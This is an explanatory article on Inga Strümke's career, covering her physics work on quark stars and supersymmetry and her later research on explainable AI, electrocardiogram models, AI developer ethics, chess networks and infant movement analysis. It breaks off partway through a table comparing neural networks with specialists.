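# Inga Strümke's career: from particle physics in Bergen to artificial intelligence at NTNU

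## Physics in Trondheim and Bergen, 2012 to 2019

Inga Strümke, born in 1989, is a Norwegian physicist who moved into artificial intelligence research and became one of Norway's best-known public voices on the subject. She took a master's degree in theoretical physics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim in 2012 and a doctorate in particle physics at the University of Bergen in 2019. She then worked at the consultancy PwC and at Simula Research Laboratory, a Norwegian research institute for computing. She returned to NTNU in the early 2020s and is now an associate professor there, according to SAP Press' *Inga Strümke*. Her popular science book *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines that think") came out in 2023 and won the Brage Prize, a Norwegian literary award. That year she also became the first NTNU researcher to receive the Research Council of Norway's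 communication award, according to NTNU's *Communicator of the year*. She is also a Senior Research Scientist II at Norsk Regnesentral (NR), the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo, according to NR's record of her February 2026 interview with NRK, *Vil ha flere kvinner og mer mangfold i kunstig intelligens*.

### A master's thesis on quark stars

Strümke wrote her master's thesis about stars, *Field Theory at finite Temperature and Density* (2012), at NTNU's Department of Physics, and then took her doctorate in Bergen. Short biographies such as Norway Summit's *Inga Strümke* introduce her as a particle physicist and start from the doctorate.

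Neutron stars are the densest stars that astronomers know of. Neutrons consist of smaller particles, quarks, which can break free at extreme densities. Even denser stars made of loose quarks could therefore exist, as another NTNU graduate who modelled them explains in a University of Oslo interview. These quark stars remain hypothetical, and a theorist can help by calculating how heavy and how large one would be.

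That calculation needs an equation of state, which gives the pressure of the matter at each density, or roughly how hard it pushes back when something squeezes it. The Tolman-Oppenheimer-Volkoff (TOV) equations then describe the balance between this pressure and gravity in general relativity:

dP/dr = −G (ρ + P/c²)(m + 4πr³P/c²) / [r²(1 − 2Gm/rc²)]

dm/dr = 4πr²ρ

Here P is the pressure at distance r from the centre, ρ the density there, m the mass inside r, G the gravitational constant and c the speed of light. Dropping the terms containing c gives Newton's version, in which each layer carries the weight of the layers above it. The relativistic terms all make gravity stronger. To model a star, one picks a pressure at the centre and steps outwards, using the equation of state at every step to get the density from the pressure. The star ends where the pressure reaches zero, and r and m at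 that point are its radius and mass. Repeating this for different central pressures gives a curve of mass against radius.

Strümke approached the equation of state in stages. She first calculated the pressure of a simplified field at finite temperature to fifth order in a series expansion and discussed whether the expansion could be trusted. She then studied the quantum theories of electromagnetism and of the strong force (which binds quarks) at high density and zero temperature. Zero temperature is a reasonable approximation for a star this dense because the heat energy is tiny compared with the energy of the tightly packed particles. From this work she derived an equation of state for quark matter, which she used in the TOV equations to obtain a range of masses and radii in which quark stars could be observed. The range depends on how accurate the models are, and she ended by discussing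 how to make them more realistic.

What she did next is unclear. The publication list on NTNU's *Inga Strumke* page begins in 2017, the year of the first paper to carry her Bergen address, and the SAP Press biography lists both degrees without dates. A Norwegian doctorate normally takes three or four years, so she may have started hers in 2015 or 2016, but that is an inference and leaves several years unaccounted for.

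### Supersymmetry after the Higgs boson

Strümke's doctoral work concerned what may lie beyond the Standard Model, the established theory of the known elementary particles and three of the four forces between them. Quarks and leptons (the electron and its relatives) make up matter, and particles called bosons carry the forces. The theory's predictions are extremely precise, but *Using Machine Learning to Scan Beyond Standard Model Parameter Spaces* (Abreu de Souza, 2024) points out that it leaves out gravity and does not explain dark matter or dark energy. The last of its particles to be found was the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. It has a mass of 125 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton.

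Supersymmetry is a proposed extension in which every known particle has a heavier partner. No experiment has observed one. It takes up much of Strümke's thesis, *Parameter Scans and Machine Learning for beyond Standard Model Physics* (2019), which is dated 2 May 2019 and had the physicist Jörn Kersten as supervisor. (The university gave her a prize for outreach in the same year.)

If supersymmetry were exact, the partners would weigh the same as the known particles and physicists would have found them long ago. Something must break the symmetry, and theorists disagree about what. One proposal, gaugino mediation, uses extra dimensions of space. Ordinary matter sits on one surface, the field that breaks supersymmetry sits on another, and only the force-carrying fields and the Higgs fields reach both. The partners of the force carriers, called gauginos, therefore get their masses directly, while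 the partners of quarks and leptons start out with almost none. These tiny starting masses are attractive because arbitrary ones would let quarks change type far more often than they do in experiments.

The Higgs measurement was a problem for the idea. In the simplest supersymmetric theories, the Higgs mass is calculated rather than chosen, and before quantum corrections it cannot exceed about 91 GeV. The rest of the measured mass has to come from those corrections, mainly from the top quark and its two partners, the stops. The corrections can be large enough if the stops are very heavy, or if they are lighter but mix strongly. The strength of the mixing depends on trilinear couplings, terms that link a Higgs field to two partner particles. Gaugino mediation in its original form suppresses these couplings, so the stops have to be very heavy.

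Heisig, Kersten and colleagues (2017), in *Trilinear-Augmented Gaugino Mediation*, a paper with Strümke as fourth author, restored the couplings by letting the Higgs fields interact with the symmetry-breaking field in a way that the first versions of the model had left out. When one eliminates the auxiliary fields from the equations, trilinear couplings appear with the strength

A₀ = b (M_c/M)^(D−4) ⟨F_S⟩/M

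where b is the strength of the added interaction, D the number of spacetime dimensions, M_c the energy scale set by the size of the extra ones, M the energy at which the theory stops being valid and ⟨F_S⟩ the amount of supersymmetry breaking. The new terms are proportional to the couplings that already give quarks and leptons their masses, so the problem of quarks changing type does not come back. For one representative choice of the other parameters, a 125 GeV Higgs needs a gaugino mass of about 6 TeV (6,000 GeV) without trilinear couplings. As the couplings grow, the required mass falls to about 2 TeV before it rises again, and at 2 TeV some of the partners come within reach of colliders.

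In the thesis abstract, Strümke describes these models as "previously thought to be ruled out" by the Higgs mass. Heisig and colleagues make a milder claim, that the model survives without the couplings but its partners are then too heavy to be of much interest to experimenters. The 6 TeV figure is also uncertain, because theorists can calculate the Higgs mass in this model only to within about 2 GeV. That alone spreads the required gaugino mass over 3 to 8 TeV. The spread is much narrower where the trilinear couplings are large, which is the case the paper's argument depends on. Kersten presented the work at a summer school in Corfu in September 2017, and the write-up is *Gaugino Mediation with Large Trilinears* (Heisig, Kersten and colleagues, 2018).

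Two other projects in the thesis are about dark matter. One concerns heavy particles that decay late enough to disturb the formation of the first atomic nuclei after the Big Bang. Strümke combined the limits from this effect with collider searches and the measured amount of dark matter into a single likelihood, and used it to guide a search through the theory's free parameters (the "parameter scans" of the title). The other was a contribution to the proposal for e-ASTROGAM, a gamma-ray space telescope, on signals that dark matter could leave in a relatively unexplored energy range.

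### Two Higgs bosons of equal mass

Machine learning means programming a computer by letting it find patterns in examples instead of writing out the rules. The Bergen papers use it to build classifiers, trained models that sort cases into categories, usually with a score for each category. Here a case is an "event", the debris of one collision, described by a list of numbers such as the particles' momenta and directions. Nobody can label real events with certainty, so physicists use simulated collisions, for which they know the true category, 0 or 1. A classifier is a function with many adjustable parameters that turns the list into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the parameters to bring the scores as close as possible to the true labels. Physicists then test the classifier on events that were not used in training.

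In *Signal mixture estimation for degenerate heavy Higgses using a deep neural network*, Kvellestad, Maeland and Strümke (2018) considered a hypothetical LHC discovery that looks like one new particle but is actually two. Theories with a second set of Higgs fields predict five Higgs bosons instead of one, and two of the neutral ones, H and A, may have nearly the same mass. They set both masses to 450 GeV. In their scenario, H and A differ only in a property called CP, which describes how a particle behaves when matter is swapped for antimatter and the result is viewed in a mirror.

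Both H and A can decay into two tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron, and CP affects the angle between the planes in which the taus decay. The distribution of this angle is a shallow cosine wave for A and the same wave shifted by half a turn for H. The two distributions overlap so much that even at the angle where they differ most, one type is only about 1.7 times as likely as the other.

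The alternative was a neural network, a classifier made of layers of simple connected units. It took 26 numbers per event, passed them through three hidden layers of 500, 1,000 and 100 units, and trained on equal numbers of H and A events. Given a random H event and a random A event, it ranked them correctly about 63% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a network given only the angle and 50% for guessing. A network given only the momenta of the decay products did equally well, so it had extracted the information in the angle without anyone defining the angle.

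At 63%, sorting single events is close to hopeless. But the aim was to find the share α of A events in a whole collection, and for that many weak hints add up. The network's scores y follow one distribution for pure A events and another for pure H events, both known from simulation, and a mixed collection must follow

p(y) = α p_A(y) + (1 − α) p_H(y)

The estimate of α is then the value that makes the observed scores most probable. Kvellestad and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated sets of 100 events each and compared it with the same fit to the angle alone. Using the scores reduced the typical error in α by roughly 20%, from 0.27 to 0.21, or from 0.45 to 0.37 when they blurred the data to imitate a real detector.

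The gain is real but limited, because an error of 0.37 is very large for a quantity that runs from 0 to 1. Kvellestad and colleagues concede that 100 events are probably too few, and their scenario predicts no more than about 100 by the end of the LHC's third run. They also left out background, the ordinary Standard Model collisions that look like the signal. They expected the network to handle background better than the angle would, but did not test this.

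### The search for sneutrinos

The main difficulty in the next project was background. The work on gaugino mediation had turned up viable cases in which the lightest partner with observable effects at a collider is the sneutrino, the partner of a neutrino. It leaves no trace in the detector, so physicists have to infer it from momentum that seems to be missing. In the thesis, Strümke used boosted decision trees to look for such events. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about an event, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Strümke and four co-authors later presented the work in *Beyond Cuts in Small Signal Scenarios* (Alvestad, Fomin and colleagues, 2021), which added a neural network for comparison and was published in the *European Physical Journal C* in 2023.

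They simulated collisions that produce two taus of the same charge and a muon (another relative of the electron) of the opposite charge. The Standard Model should yield 6,963 such events in the amount of data that the LHC collected from 2015 to 2018. The number of additional sneutrino events depends on unknown parameters, so Alvestad and colleagues chose ten sets of values. They focused on two of these, a favourable case with 522 sneutrino events and a hard one with 24.

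Physicists traditionally select events by making cuts, which means keeping only those in which certain quantities exceed a threshold. In the favourable case, the best cuts required a total transverse momentum (perpendicular to the beam) of at least 125 GeV and a second quantity, calculated from the taus and the missing momentum, of at least 250 GeV. With a classifier, they make a single cut, on its score. The measure of success is the significance z, roughly the number of standard deviations by which the event count exceeds the count expected from background alone. Physicists customarily require a z of at least five before they announce a discovery.

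| Method | Favourable case: signal and background events kept | Favourable case: z | Hard case: z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional cuts | 148 and 143 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| Boosted decision trees | 198 and 108 | 15.5 | 0.57 |
| Neural network | 188 and 77 | 16.7 | 0.63 |

The classifiers perform better in both cases, but in the less favourable one the significance is still far too low to detect even after they double it. A search at the LHC's ATLAS detector had already excluded the more favourable case. Alvestad and colleagues did not simulate a detector and assumed that every tau would be identified, so they advise readers to trust the comparison between methods more than the absolute values.

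The true physical parameters may differ from those in the training data. To test the effect of this, Alvestad and colleagues trained a network on the favourable case only, applied it to all ten cases and estimated the share of signal with the kind of fit used in the Higgs paper. For the case used in training, the estimate was 7.1% against a true 7.0%. For the others, the estimates were too low, for example 13.7% against a true 18.4%, because a signal unlike the training examples looks more like background. Underestimating the signal makes a false claim of discovery less likely, but it could lead physicists to rule out a theory wrongly. Alvestad and colleagues recommend running a traditional analysis alongside the network. The fit mostly gave higher significance than a cut on the network's score, but not where the signal was faintest.

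They also checked which measurements the classifiers relied on, a question that became Strümke's main subject after Bergen. The classifiers relied most on missing momentum and the momenta of the two taus, as a physicist would expect.

### Prior dependence

Both projects trained their classifiers on equal numbers of examples from the two categories, so that the model would learn to recognise each equally well. Real data are not balanced this way, and in the sneutrino search the background outnumbers the signal by at least ten to one. In her thesis Strümke discusses the resulting problem, known as prior dependence. How a score should be interpreted depends on how common the signal is, but the classifier's scores reflect the proportion in its training data, which differs from the real one.

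An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a classifier trained on equal shares gives an event a score of 0.9, and that among its training examples 90% of the events with that score really were signal. Such a score is then nine times as common among signal events as among background events. Now take 100,000 real events of which 1% are signal, so 1,000 signal and 99,000 background. If 9% of the signal events score about 0.9, that makes 90 events. Only 1% of the background events do so, but that makes 990. Of the 1,080 events with the score, 90 are signal, and the probability that any one of them is signal is about 8%. In general, for a score s and a true signal share π,

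P(signal) = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − s)]

which equals s only when π is one half.

The sneutrino results show the same effect. In the hard case, the decision trees kept every event that scored above 0.85. This left 10 signal events and 275 background events, so 3.5% were signal. If the scores were probabilities, at least 85% should have been signal.

The classifier is still useful because the ratio s/(1 − s) measures how much better an event fits signal than background, whatever the proportions of the two. Alvestad and colleagues set their thresholds on simulated data mixed in realistic proportions, and the mixture fit goes further by estimating the proportion from the data. Both methods still depend on the simulation. Someone has to choose which version of supersymmetry to train the classifier on, and that choice led to the low estimates for the unfamiliar cases.

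## PwC, Simula and the turn to explainable AI, 2019 to 2022

After her doctorate, Strümke left physics for consulting but kept working on how to interpret the output of trained models. *AI and ethics*, an undated talk announcement from Oslo Big Data Day, lists her as a manager for machine learning and responsible AI at PwC. Norway Summit describes her work there as trustworthy AI and algorithm auditing, which means checking whether automated decisions are correct and fair. These speaker biographies are the only sources for the PwC post, and neither gives a start or end date. The Oslo biography mentions her May 2019 doctorate, so she was at PwC at some point after that.

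The same announcement mentions earlier work in IT security and in petrophysics, the study of the physical properties of rock, which oil companies use to assess reservoirs. It gives no dates, but she probably did this work after her master's degree, between 2012 and the start of her doctorate.

Her papers help to date the Simula post. In February 2021, the preprint of *Shapley values for feature selection* listed her affiliation as SimulaMet, a research centre in Oslo. Simula owns 51% of it and Oslo Metropolitan University the rest, according to Simula's *2023 annual report* (2024). By December 2021, when Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai published *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, she had two affiliations: NTNU's Department of Engineering Cybernetics and SimulaMet's Department of Holistic Systems. This fits the Norway Summit biography, which lists her as a researcher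 at NTNU and adds that her research post in the Simula department was part-time.

### Shapley values

Most of her papers from these years concern explainable AI, the methods for finding out what a trained model's output depends on. Researchers change or remove parts of the input and observe the effect, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each part. Reading the model's parameters rarely helps, because a neural network may have millions of them and none means much alone. One purpose of explainable AI is to catch models that give right answers for wrong reasons. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis* (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) mentions a network for chest X-rays that relied on labels in the images showing which hospital department had referred the patient, and failed on images without them.

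A popular tool is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. In machine learning the contributors are features, the separate pieces of information a model receives. Each set S of features has a value v(S), for example the accuracy of a model that uses only those features. The Shapley value of feature i is the average rise in v when i is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added one at a time.

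Many orders lead to the same comparison, because it only matters which features come before i, not how they are arranged. Grouping these orders gives the formula

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, |S| the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The number of sets doubles with each new feature and passes a million at 20, so in practice researchers usually approximate the sum.

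Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the value of all the features together.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if one adds two value functions together, each feature's values add up too.

### Why fair credit can be a poor guide to selection

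Feature selection means choosing a small set of features that still allows good predictions, perhaps because each measurement costs money. *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021) argues that the Shapley axioms do not, in general, justify selecting the features with the highest Shapley values. The axioms describe a fair division of credit, which can work against the goal of selection.

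The problem is clearest when features are correlated. Suppose, using invented numbers, that features A and B are duplicates, so together they are worth 0.40, the same as either one alone. Feature C is independent of them and always adds 0.15. The table lists the gain from each feature in all six orders in which they can be added.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
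| A, B, C | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| A, C, B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| C, A, B | 0.40 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Someone who can keep only two features and picks the two ranked highest gets A and B, which together are worth 0.40. A and C together are worth 0.55, as much as all three. The calculation is correct, since symmetry requires A and B to get equal credit and efficiency requires the three values to add up to 0.55. But a ranking cannot show that B adds nothing once A is included.

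Adding a third copy of A changes the ranking again, because each copy now gets about 0.13, less than C's 0.15. Someone who can keep only one feature would pick C and get 0.15 instead of 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on how many copies of the same information are in the data.

Fryer and colleagues made their case with simple counterexamples and simulated data. They tried several versions of the Shapley value, including SHAP, which is mostly used to explain single predictions, and SAGE, which divides a model's overall performance among its features. They concluded that the axioms do not guarantee a good selection, so anyone who uses the values to select features needs some other justification. Shapley values can still be useful for selection, because averaging over many sets of features helps when features work only in combination. If two features are worthless separately but worth 0.50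 together, a method that tests features one by one finds nothing, while the Shapley values are 0.25 each.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) had already noted that the axioms do not apply directly to selection, because a selection method returns a set of features and not a number for each. Later papers went further. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions the axioms even for measuring importance, because it finds it unclear why importance should depend on every possible smaller model, or why it should be additive when features interact. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which cites Fryer and colleagues, argues against using the values to explain predictions. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) does too, and concludes that they can mislead human decision-makers.

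Strümke continued to use and develop the method. NTNU lists two other papers she wrote with Fryer and Nguyen, one from 2020 on confidence intervals for Shapley values and one from 2021 on a version that detects non-linear relationships. Her later work at NTNU applies explanation methods to chess programs, robots and infant movement.

### Explaining electrocardiogram models

At Simula, Strümke also took part in medical research by large teams. Two of the resulting papers concern the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat normally produces a small P wave, then a sharp spike called the QRS complex, whose peak is the R wave, and then a T wave. Doctors measure the heights of these waves and the intervals between them.

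Strümke is the eighth of 17 authors on the paper by Hicks and colleagues. According to its contribution statement, five others conceived the experiments and analysed the results. Her only listed contribution is reviewing the manuscript, which all the authors did. The paper is therefore better evidence about the group she worked in than about her own ideas.

The team trained neural networks on ECGs from 8,939 people in one Danish population study and tested them on ECGs from 6,667 people in another. The networks predicted quantities that included seven standard measurements, such as the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. With a single representative heartbeat as input, the average error for this interval was 3.1 milliseconds, compared with 21.7 milliseconds for always guessing the average interval.

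Two cardiologists measured 20 of the ECGs by hand. The study treated a commercial ECG program's measurements as correct, and the network had learned to reproduce that program's measurements. The cardiologists' average errors for the QT interval were 15.8 and 9.2 milliseconds, even after the team corrected for each doctor's tendency to measure long or short. The network's average error was 3.7 milliseconds. Hicks and colleagues conclude that the network outperformed the cardiologists by a large margin, but the comparison shows that it agreed more closely with the program, not necessarily that it was more accurate.

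To explain the predictions, the team adapted Grad-CAM, a method for image classifiers. The network slides many filters along the recording, and each filter produces a curve that is high wherever its pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in each curve would change the output, weights the curves accordingly and adds them up to make a heat map of the parts of the recording that mattered most. The heat maps mostly highlighted the waves a cardiologist would use for the same measurement.

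The team also checked the networks without heat maps, by replacing one wave of the ECG at a time with a straight line and running the networks again. They did this for the networks that predicted measurements and for one that predicted the person's sex, which is nearly impossible for a cardiologist to tell from an ECG.

| Part removed | Average error, QT interval | Accuracy, sex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.1 ms | 88.8% |
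| P wave | 3.2 ms | 87.5% |
| QRS complex | 31.8 ms | 62.4% |
| T wave | 47.4 ms | 79.8% |

The QT results are expected, since the P wave lies outside that interval. The QRS complex mattered most for predicting sex, and the heat maps specifically highlighted the falling side of the R wave. Hicks and colleagues present this as an example of how a network can lead to new medical knowledge.

The evidence for that is mixed. The team used the duration of the QRS complex and the heights and timing of its waves in logistic regression, a much simpler model. It predicted sex correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 69% when it used only the duration. The clue from the heat maps therefore helped, but it recovered only four of the 20 percentage points between the duration alone and the full network. A heat map shows where the important information is but not what it consists of, and Hicks and colleagues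 acknowledge that the falling side of the R wave is probably not the only source of information.

Strümke also co-authored *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (2023), in which Storås, Andersen and colleagues returned to the subject. A later review, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, still calls interpretability probably the most common objection to such models.

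### Artificial electrocardiograms

Medical models need large amounts of data, but privacy law makes it hard to share patient records, particularly between Europe and the United States. *DeepFake electrocardiograms using generative adversarial networks are the beginning of the end* (Thambawita, Isaksen and colleagues, 2021) proposed sharing artificial ECGs instead. Strümke is the thirteenth of its 18 authors.

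They used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an artificial ECG. The discriminator receives real and artificial ECGs and scores each one on how real it looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds better and the generator to get higher scores, so the artificial ECGs become more realistic.

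The team trained the generators on 7,233 ECGs from the same two Danish studies, all of which a commercial program had classified as normal. They left out abnormal ECGs so that the generators would not combine conditions that cannot occur together. To compare two generators, they used the same program to assess 10,000 artificial ECGs from each at several stages of training. At their best, a modified sound generator produced 72.5% normal ECGs and a new design called Pulse2Pulse produced 81.6%. The team then generated 150,000 ECGs with Pulse2Pulse and released the 121,977 that the program classified as normal.

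The artificial ECGs resemble the real ones in many respects. The average QT interval is 395 milliseconds in both groups, and it varies with heart rate in much the same way. Small details are less accurate. The P wave, for example, lasts 117 milliseconds on average in the artificial ECGs and 105 in the real ones. Thambawita and colleagues suggest that the network may concentrate on the larger waves.

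They conclude that the artificial ECGs can replace real data because the recordings are not linked to any individual, but this goes beyond what they tested. A generator can memorise some of its training examples, and the main text describes no check for near copies of real recordings. The team also did not train a diagnostic model on artificial ECGs and test it on real patients. A collection of only normal ECGs would not be enough to teach a model to recognise disease.

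Other researchers have discussed the work. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Modeling Bio-Electric Fields in Medicine*, a review, lists it among methods for protecting privacy. *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, a study of artificial heart images, warns that the same result could be "the beginning of the confusion" if nobody can tell artificial data from real data.

### A licence for AI developers

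The paper on the social dilemma is about the people who build such systems. Strümke and her two colleagues begin with the example of a company developing a tool to guide hiring decisions. Its developers discover that the tool discriminates against minorities, and correcting this may make it perform worse. They tell management, which ignores them or threatens to replace them. Strümke and her colleagues generalised the example from developers who had approached them at conferences and asked whether to risk their jobs. The paper does not survey how common such cases are.

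Strümke and her colleagues define a social dilemma as a situation in which society would be best off if everyone behaved in a certain way, but individuals don't because they would lose too much. A developer who refuses to build the hiring tool may lose their job, and the company can find somebody else to finish it. If every developer refused, the company could not replace anyone, and the tool would not be built. Companies face a similar dilemma, since one that spends time on ethical analysis may fall behind its competitors. Strümke and her colleagues argue that solving the developers' dilemma would solve this one too, because no company could gain an advantage from work that nobody was willing to do.

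They do not think ethical guidelines are enough, because most are vague and voluntary and management can overrule them. They support legislation but expect it to lag behind the technology, and they fear that banning everything that could be misused would hurt small companies most. Placing ethicists in development teams does not remove the dilemma either, because the ethicists are employees too.

As a remedy, they propose making AI development a single profession, modelled on medicine, with a binding code of ethics and a licence requirement for anyone developing medium- or high-risk systems. National organisations would maintain the code and keep registers of developers, and a developer who broke the code could lose the licence. An employer would gain little by replacing someone who refused to break the code, because the replacement would be bound by it too. Strümke also made the case to a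 general audience. NTNU lists a 2021 article that she and Ishita Barua wrote for the newspaper *Aftenposten*, with a title calling for AI developers to have a professional ethics like that of doctors.

This protection works only if employers cannot use people outside the profession, and it is unclear who belongs to it. AI projects involve statisticians, engineers, doctors and self-taught programmers, some of whom already have professional codes while others have no accreditation. A company could claim that its staff are not AI developers, or move the work to a country without licensing, which is easier with software than with treating patients.

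Strümke and colleagues acknowledge the problem of definition, and the risks that rival organisations will publish competing codes and that large technology companies will influence them. They reply that critics treat these conditions as fixed, when the proposal is meant to change them. A legal requirement to hold a licence would force someone to decide who needs one, and until someone does, developers will face the dilemma alone.

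This is a good argument for trying to draw the line, but where to draw it is outside the paper's scope. The paper also does not explain how national licences would stop work from moving abroad. Strümke and colleagues concede that professional codes may have less effect than they believe, but they still call removing the dilemma necessary, though not sufficient, for ethical AI development.

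## Research and posts at NTNU and Norsk Regnesentral, 2021 to 2026

By December 2021 Strümke was working at NTNU's Department of Engineering Cybernetics alongside her part-time post at Simula. She later became an associate professor in the Department of Computer Science and joined the Norwegian Open AI Lab (NAIL). The dates are only roughly known. She appears as "our researcher" in spring 2023 items on the lab's news page, NTNU's *News*, and as an associate professor in items from 2024. She may already have had the professorship by 2023 if "researcher" was used loosely.

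The lab is mainly a network. NTNU's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the IE Faculty* describes it as a permanent initiative that connects the university's AI researchers with companies, public bodies and other research centres. The regional bank SpareBank 1 SMN is investing 40 million kroner over five years in research with the lab on responsible AI and financial crime, and in training for local businesses.

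At NTNU, Strümke continued the work on explainable AI that she had begun at Simula, but with different kinds of models. Several of them choose actions, such as a thruster setting or a chess move, and an explanation has to show what the choice depended on.

### Ships and robots

The first of these models was a neural network that docked a simulated ship, turning measurements such as the ship's position and speed into commands for its thrusters. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Explaining a deep reinforcement learning docking agent*. The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

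They explained it with a second, simpler model, a linear model tree, built to imitate the network. The tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements and so sorts every situation into one of many groups. Each group has its own formula for a command y:

y ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here the x's are the measurements, and b and the w's are numbers fitted to the network's behaviour in that group. The product wᵢxᵢ is the contribution of measurement i to the command. These contributions are quick to calculate, so the tree can run beside the network and explain each command as the ship moves. Gjærum and colleagues made the trees more accurate and faster to build by controlling the order in which the questions could use the measurements. They also designed separate displays for developers and seafarers, who need different information.

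Two papers from 2023 developed the idea. *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents in real-time robotic applications* compared ways of building the trees and found that one tree should predict all the commands together, because the commands depend on each other. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* used the trees to answer "what if" questions, such as how far from the quay the ship would have had to be for the network to set a lower speed. Some answers are physically impossible, and the paper discusses how to deal with them.

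The weakness of the approach is that the explanation describes the tree, so where the tree imitates the network badly, the explanation can be clear but wrong about what the network did.

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2022), Remman, Strümke and Lekkas studied a robot arm that moves a lever. They compared the usual way of calculating Shapley values, which credits a measurement only for its direct effect on the output, with a causal version that also credits it for effects that pass through other measurements. The causal version's explanations agreed better with human intuition. That makes them easier to accept, though an accurate explanation of a neural network need not be intuitive.

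### What a chess network has learned

Chess suits this kind of research because people already have names for much of what matters in the game. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) asked whether its network had nevertheless learned ideas that human players use. AlphaZero is not public, so outsiders could not repeat the tests on it.

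Strümke studied the question with Patrik Hammersborg, then a master's student at NTNU. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022), they trained their own networks on small chessboards, which takes far less computing power than the full game. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2024), they moved to full-size chess and used large open-source networks about as strong as AlphaZero.

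A concept, in these studies, is anything about a position that a simple program can calculate. It may be a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a player has both bishops, or a number, such as the difference in value between the two sides' pieces. The test for a yes-or-no concept has four steps:

1. Collect many positions and let the program label each one 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not.
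2. Run the positions through the chess network and record the activations in one of its layers. These are the numbers that the layer passes on to the next.
3. Train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations alone. The chess network itself stays unchanged.
4. Test the probe on new positions. If the two labels are equally common, guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, and a much higher figure means that the layer contains information about the concept.

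The probe is kept simple on purpose. It calculates

p = σ(w·z + b)

where z is the list of activations, w a list of weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training also penalises large weights, so that the probe relies on few activations. A more powerful probe could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces, and its success would say little about the chess network. For concepts that are numbers, the probe predicts the number directly.

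Repeating the test for every layer, and for copies of the network saved during training, shows where a concept can be found and when it appeared. McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became easy to read from AlphaZero's network as it trained. Hammersborg and Strümke obtained similar results with the open-source networks, which let other researchers repeat the tests without access to a company's model.

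A successful probe shows that the network contains certain information, for example about the bishops, but not that it uses this information to choose a move. The second part of the 2024 paper therefore controls which parts of the position reach the network. If the network has no access to a piece, that piece cannot have influenced its output. Hammersborg and Strümke say that the resulting pictures are guaranteed to highlight all the information that the network used and nothing else.

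Heat maps like those in the electrocardiogram studies offer no such guarantee, since they estimate importance from how sensitive the output is to the input. The new method is designed for inputs made up of separate, countable parts, such as chess squares, which each hold a particular piece or are empty. A photograph has no obvious equivalent of an empty square. The guarantee covers only which pieces a move depended on, such as a rook and two pawns, and not how the network used them.

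In between, Hammersborg and Strümke proposed a way to make the concepts visible. *Concept backpropagation* (2023) starts from a trained probe and changes the input step by step so that the probe detects more of the concept. The changes show what the network and probe together treat as the concept. If several things change at once, the network may not separate the concept from others.

### Predicting cerebral palsy from infants' movements

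Strümke's most recent group of studies concerns cerebral palsy, a lifelong movement disorder caused by damage to the developing brain. Early treatment may help, but doctors often cannot diagnose the disorder until a child is at least a year old. Specialists can estimate the risk at about three months by watching how an infant moves. Healthy infants make small, continuous "fidgety" movements at that age, and a lack of these movements is a warning sign. Few hospitals have enough people trained to assess them.

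In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy From Spontaneous Movements in Infants at High Risk*, Groos and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict cerebral palsy from video. Strümke was not involved, but her later papers build on this line of work. The study used recordings of 557 infants with a high risk of brain injury from 13 hospitals in Belgium, India, Norway and the United States. Software first tracks points on the body, such as the wrists and hips, and turns each video into a moving stick figure. A graph convolutional network then analyses the figure by repeatedly combining each point's movement with that of the points connected to it.

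Groos and colleagues tested the method on 139 infants whose data they had kept out of the training set. The table compares the method with the specialists' assessment, which was available for 135 of those infants.

| | Neural networks | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Infants with cerebral palsy who were identified | 15 of 21 (71%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Infants without it who were correctly cleared | 111 of 118 (94%) | 102 of 115 (89%) |
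| Infants judged to be at risk who did have it | 15 of 22 (68%) | 14 of 27 (52%) |

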